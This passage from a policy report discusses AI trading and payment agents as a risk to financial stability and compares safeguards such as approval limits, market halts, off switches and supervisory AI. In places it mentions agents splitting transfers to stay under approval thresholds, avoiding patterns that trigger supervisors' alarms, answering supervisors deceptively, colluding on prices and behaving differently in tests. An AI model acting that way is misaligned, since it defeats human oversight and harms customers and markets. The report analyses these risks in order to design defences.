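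The same report gives an example of correlated behaviour that doesn't depend on AI agents. Hedge funds in many countries use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. When some had to reduce their borrowing, this apparently helped push up French interest rates, though the effect on other markets was small. A regulator worried about similar trades therefore has reason to look first at borrowing and crowded strategies, whether people or agents choose the trades.

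### Project Logos

The Bank is also trying to produce its own evidence. It works on Project Logos with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which language-model agents manage portfolios.

An outline from the BIS lists what the partners want to do:

1. observe how the agents behave
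2. compare them with programs that follow simple fixed rules
3. find out what makes the agents act alike
4. see whether they enlarge price movements under stress
5. try out ways of changing their behaviour

The comparison with simple programs is especially useful. If those programs crash the simulated market as often as language models do, the cause is the market's rules or the supply of buyers, and restricting language models would not help much. The fourth aim also requires prices that react to the agents' trades, which the ECB's fund experiment lacked.

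The partners plan to report on this first version, but the project was still under way in late November 2026, and no findings seem to be public. Even good results would not be conclusive, because Breeden mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A simulation also leaves out the career worries and legal duties of the people who would deploy the agents, unless its designers include them.

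As one remedy, she hopes to explore giving agents public aims as well as private ones. For example, a fund could instruct its agent not to sell into a market that is already collapsing. If only one fund did this, its clients would bear losses that others avoided, so it would have a reason to remove the instruction. The remedy therefore probably needs a rule that applies to every fund.

### Bank runs that customers' agents could start

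Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan on 16 November that large banks already encounter AI agents that try to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot tell whether the customer has agreed (Infobae, *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas*, 2026). A survey of firms can easily miss this risk. Barr named no banks and gave no number of cases.

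Until now, worried customers have had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, Barr said, a bank run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or a regulator could step in.

People can already withdraw money quickly with their phones. On 9 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. AI agents would decide faster, but withdrawals would still pass through the bank's own systems, where it can limit them. The warning of a run "within minutes" therefore describes what could happen without such limits, and nobody has yet observed such a run.

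Barr also spoke about herding by trading models and learning algorithms that collude or manipulate prices without being instructed to. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* mentions that 87% of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its latest stability report named AI as an important risk. That figure is weak evidence of concern about agents, because the worries included cyberattacks, the debts of AI companies and a fall in their share prices. Barr gave his personal views and described himself as optimistic about AI in the long run.

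### Brakes on single firms and on whole markets

International guidance has so far dealt mostly with what happens inside individual firms. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, published draft practices for the responsible use of AI and asked for comments. According to CNA, the FSB called for tighter safeguards because agents are especially hard for people to oversee. In November, Business Quarter described 12 practices in areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling.

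Practices like these could have saved Knight Capital, but they would have done much less to prevent the flash crash of May 2010, where no single program was at fault. Preventing that kind of failure requires controls on the links between firms. The table shows how the main proposals would work. Its last column is guesswork, since nobody has tried these controls in a market with many AI agents.

| Brake | What triggers it | Who acts | How fast | What agents might do in anticipation |
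|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A large or risky action | A customer or employee | Minutes to hours | Split the action into small ones |
| A firm's off switch | A fault that someone notices | The firm | Seconds after the decision | Rivals' agents trade ahead of the shutdown |
| Market-wide halt | A price fall or evidence of faulty AI | The exchange | Instantly for prices, unclear for faults | Sell before the halt |
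| Supervisor's AI | Unusual patterns in firms' data | Software, then officials | Depends on how often firms send data | Avoid the patterns that raise an alarm |
| Automatic emergency lending | A preset measure of stress | The central bank's software | Seconds | Take more risk beforehand |
| Trading in batches | Nothing, because it is always on | The exchange | Always on | Move to a market without batches |

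### Approval thresholds

Barr wants banks to verify a customer's explicit consent to each specific action of an agent, while Breeden doubts that a person can approve everything. Both positions make sense in their own setting. A customer may make three large transfers a year, but a trading firm's agents may propose hundreds of trades an hour. The number of reviewers the firm needs is

reviewers = proposals per hour × share sent for approval × minutes per review / 60

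Reviewing 500 proposals an hour at two minutes each would take 17 people. If the firm sends only the riskiest 5% for approval, one person is enough. But it then has to identify that 5%, and a threshold based on size would miss a thousand small sales that together move the price.

For deposits, the details of the limit matter just as much. Suppose 200,000 customers each keep €50,000 at a bank, or €10 billion in all. If customers must confirm any transfer above €5,000, an agent can simply make eleven smaller ones. A daily limit of €5,000 without confirmation is harder to avoid. If every agent decides to leave and a fifth of the customers quickly confirm a full withdrawal, the bank loses

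40,000 × €50,000 + 160,000 × €5,000 = €2.8 billion

on the first day instead of €10 billion. (All these numbers are invented.) The bank and the central bank would then have a night to respond.

Limits can also make a run start sooner. From 2014, some American money-market funds could charge a fee or block withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors withdrew money faster from funds close to that threshold, and in 2023 regulators removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions. An agent that knew about the €5,000 limit might start moving money at the first rumour, because waiting would leave it at the back of a ten-day queue.

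These plans work only if banks can recognise agents. Some financial institutions already restrict automated access to accounts, according to Business Quarter, but an agent with a customer's password can get around this by logging in as the customer. Banks might do better to offer reliable but limited access to agents that identify themselves. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA now expects firms to plan for this, including how they would check what a customer has allowed an agent to do.

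### Halts and off switches

To halt a whole market because of faulty AI, an exchange needs a way to tell when AI is at fault. A falling price isn't enough, because prices also fall on bad news. Regulators needed almost five months to publish their main account of the flash crash. European rules require firms to name the algorithm behind a trade in their reports to regulators, but these aren't due until the end of the next working day. Unless exchanges get this information immediately, a halt for AI will in practice be an ordinary price-based halt, with the same difficulties that appeared in August 2015.

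Traders also anticipate halts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The two limits were so close that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had to hurry. On 7 January the market reached both within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four days. Shares might have fallen sharply anyway, but the rush to sell after the pause is consistent with a fear of being locked in. AI agents could calculate the distance to the next limit continuously and react sooner.

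An off switch at a single firm is easier to build. European rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. But cancelling orders doesn't remove the shares and debts the firm already has, and someone has to manage them without the agents. If many firms used their switches at the same time, their offers to buy would also disappear, as happened in May 2010.

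The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of these problems among experts from finance, technology and universities. Off switches might be too slow, or might block payments that people need. Breeden has suggested that one bank might take over another's basic services in a cyberattack, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do in wartime. A similar arrangement would make switching off a bank's agents much less disruptive, so staff would hesitate less for fear of a false alarm.

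### Supervisors with their own AI

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that authorities need their own AI systems, because officials who rely on periodic reports will respond too late to a crisis that lasts minutes or hours. They propose direct links between the authorities' systems and those of private firms. A supervisor could then ask each firm's AI what it would do if prices fell by 10%. If 20 firms each planned to sell €1 billion of the same bond in a market that could absorb only €5 billion, the supervisor would see the danger before anyone sold, even though each plan looked harmless on its own.

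The answers would be useful only if the agents later did what they said they would. An agent might change its plan after learning that others also intended to sell, and a firm might train its agent to give answers that please the supervisor. Regulators could check past answers against real trades, but severe crises, when accurate answers matter most, are too rare to provide many checks.

British authorities have begun with simpler tasks. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, calls for AI tools that detect risks across the whole system. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is developing a "market first responder agent" to help supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets. If such a tool ran on the same model as the firms' agents, it might make the same mistakes. Claude 3.5 misread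 red and green in Hansen and Lee's experiment, so a supervisor's version of it could have approved trades it should have questioned.

Danielsson and Uthemann also favour emergency lending that starts automatically when a measure of stress reaches a set level. Silicon Valley Bank shows why time matters. It could not borrow what it needed quickly because it had not lodged enough collateral with the Federal Reserve. But central banks usually prefer to keep their help uncertain, so that banks don't rely on it. An adaptive agent would soon learn to rely on automatic lending. After several episodes in which the loans arrived in time, it would underestimate the cost of risky investments, and its owner would take more risk. A high interest rate on the loans would reduce this effect.

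### Trading in batches

In 2015, Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a way to slow trading that doesn't depend on a warning signal. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so whoever reacts first to news can trade at an outdated price. They compared the E-mini future with a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical price gap between the two lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from trading on one hardly changed. Traders were spending more and more on speed to compete for the same profit.

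Their solution is to collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them out together at one price. A faster trader gains only if an auction takes place after its order arrives and before the slower trader's does. For news that comes at a random moment, the chance of this is

difference in reaction time / time between auctions

up to a maximum of 100%. If one program is 0.1 milliseconds faster and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, speed matters for 0.1% of news. Agents that run on language models are a different matter. If one needs 5 seconds to read a report and another needs 20, the faster agent wins every time with such short intervals. Reducing its advantage to 10% would take auctions 150 seconds apart, and many investors would not want to wait that long.

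Batch auctions also do little to help when all the agents want to sell. Collecting orders gives buyers time to arrive, but if none come, the auction price is very low or there is no trade. An exchange that introduces batch auctions may also lose customers to continuous markets if its competitors don't introduce them too. Taiwan's stock exchange used auctions for many years before it switched to continuous trading in 2020, which suggests that they are practical but that exchanges may not choose to keep them.

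### What early rules might cost

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most of the firms the Bank met in late 2025 saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. They said that differences between countries' rules already raised their costs and slowed their use of AI. Firms naturally prefer fewer rules, but their criticism of old methods is reasonable. Several said that checking how a model turns inputs into outputs no longer works well for complex AI, so a rule requiring such checks would add work without adding much safety.

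In the speech *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, Cook (2025), another Federal Reserve governor, says that generative AI in trading could increase stability as well as reduce it. One reason to think it could increase stability is that Hansen and Lee's language models mostly traded on their own information. Slowing every agent would also slow the useful ones. If an agent needs approval to buy after a crash, shares stay cheap for longer, and other investors may take the low price as bad news.

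Whether a rule is worthwhile depends on a simple comparison:

yearly reduction in the chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis > yearly cost of the rule

In an invented example, a rule costs £300 million a year and a crisis would cost £60 billion. To justify its cost, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of a crisis by half a percentage point. A strict rule would probably not achieve that today, because so few firms let agents trade or make payments. It might do so later, but by then firms would have built their business around agents and would have to rebuild it. Jessica Rusu of the FCA made a similar point in October, when she said firms should not leave controls until after deployment.

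This favours starting with measures that are easy to introduce now and hard to add later. The best candidate is a reliable way to identify an agent, its owner and what it is allowed to do. Approval limits for customers' agents depend on it, as does any halt meant to stop faulty AI without affecting other traders.
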